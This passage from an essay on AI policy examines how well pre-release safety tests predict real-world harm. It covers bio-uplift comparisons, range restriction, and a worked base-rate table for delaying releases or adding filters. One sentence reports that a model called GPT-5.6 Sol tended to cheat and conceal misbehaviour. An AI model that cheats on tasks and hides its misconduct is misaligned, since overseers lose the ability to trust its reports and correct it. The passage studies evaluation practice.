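Other results have supported a release. Before launching its model Beam, the AI company Reflection tested whether an early version gave a beginner more help than Kimi K3, an existing model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). This comparison makes sense for a release decision, because what matters is the additional risk. But the plans concerned only one virus, and nobody tried them in a laboratory. The report says that because of the small sample and an extreme result, it can only conclude that neither model gives beginners material help. A small, noisy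 sample doesn't support that conclusion, because it leaves unclear whether the models give material help.

Researchers would have to compare test results before release with behaviour afterwards across many models to find out how well such tests work. There is little public evidence of this kind. The closest example is GPT-5.6 Sol, where METR's observations and incidents OpenAI had recorded both showed a tendency to cheat and conceal misbehaviour. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one model, and OpenAI's records came from internal use.

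Using safety tests to decide which models to release also makes the tests harder to check. Because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can see how it would have behaved with the public. If developers release only models that pass, researchers can find dangerous models that the tests missed but not safe models that the tests wrongly stopped. The models that pass also have similar scores, so range restriction will weaken any correlation between scores and later behaviour.

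Outsiders often depend on the developer for information too. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Should anyone act on such tests?

A test can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm and still be worth acting on. Suppose that 5% of new models would cause serious harm, and that a test flags 80% of those and 20% of the safe ones. For every 1,000 models:

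| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Passed | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Only 17% of flagged models are harmful, but if delaying a model prevents the harm, the delay is worthwhile whenever the harm would be more than 5.75 times as bad as the delay. If only one model in 1,000 is harmful, the harm has to be about 250 times as bad. A disaster that killed many people could easily exceed either threshold.

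The case against acting is that nobody knows the figures in such a table. Without data on outcomes, an evaluator can't estimate what share of harmful models a test catches, and a guess can support almost any decision. Most experts overestimated how much the 2025 models would help beginners in the laboratory, and the METR post says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. Delaying a release also keeps users from benefiting from the model, and filters can block legitimate scientific questions. Passing a test can also do harm if it leads a company to drop other precautions.

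The reply is that releasing a model without waiting for a trial is also a decision on imperfect evidence. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, while the laboratory trial took four people working full time for over a year. Four new frontier models came out during that trial. If a company waited for a trial to prove a model dangerous, it would usually have replaced the model by the time the results came in.

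Developers also have cheaper options than holding back a release. Suppose a filter costs a tenth as much as a delay and prevents half the harm. For a flagged model in the table, the filter would be worth adding if the harm cost more than about 1.15 times as much as the delay, whereas the delay itself would be worthwhile only above 5.75 times. The METR post recommends building such safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because they take months to develop and improve with use. It also proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmarks.

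That plan depends on being able to reverse a release. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can tighten the safeguards when a trial finds a problem, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, so the evidence has to be good enough before release.
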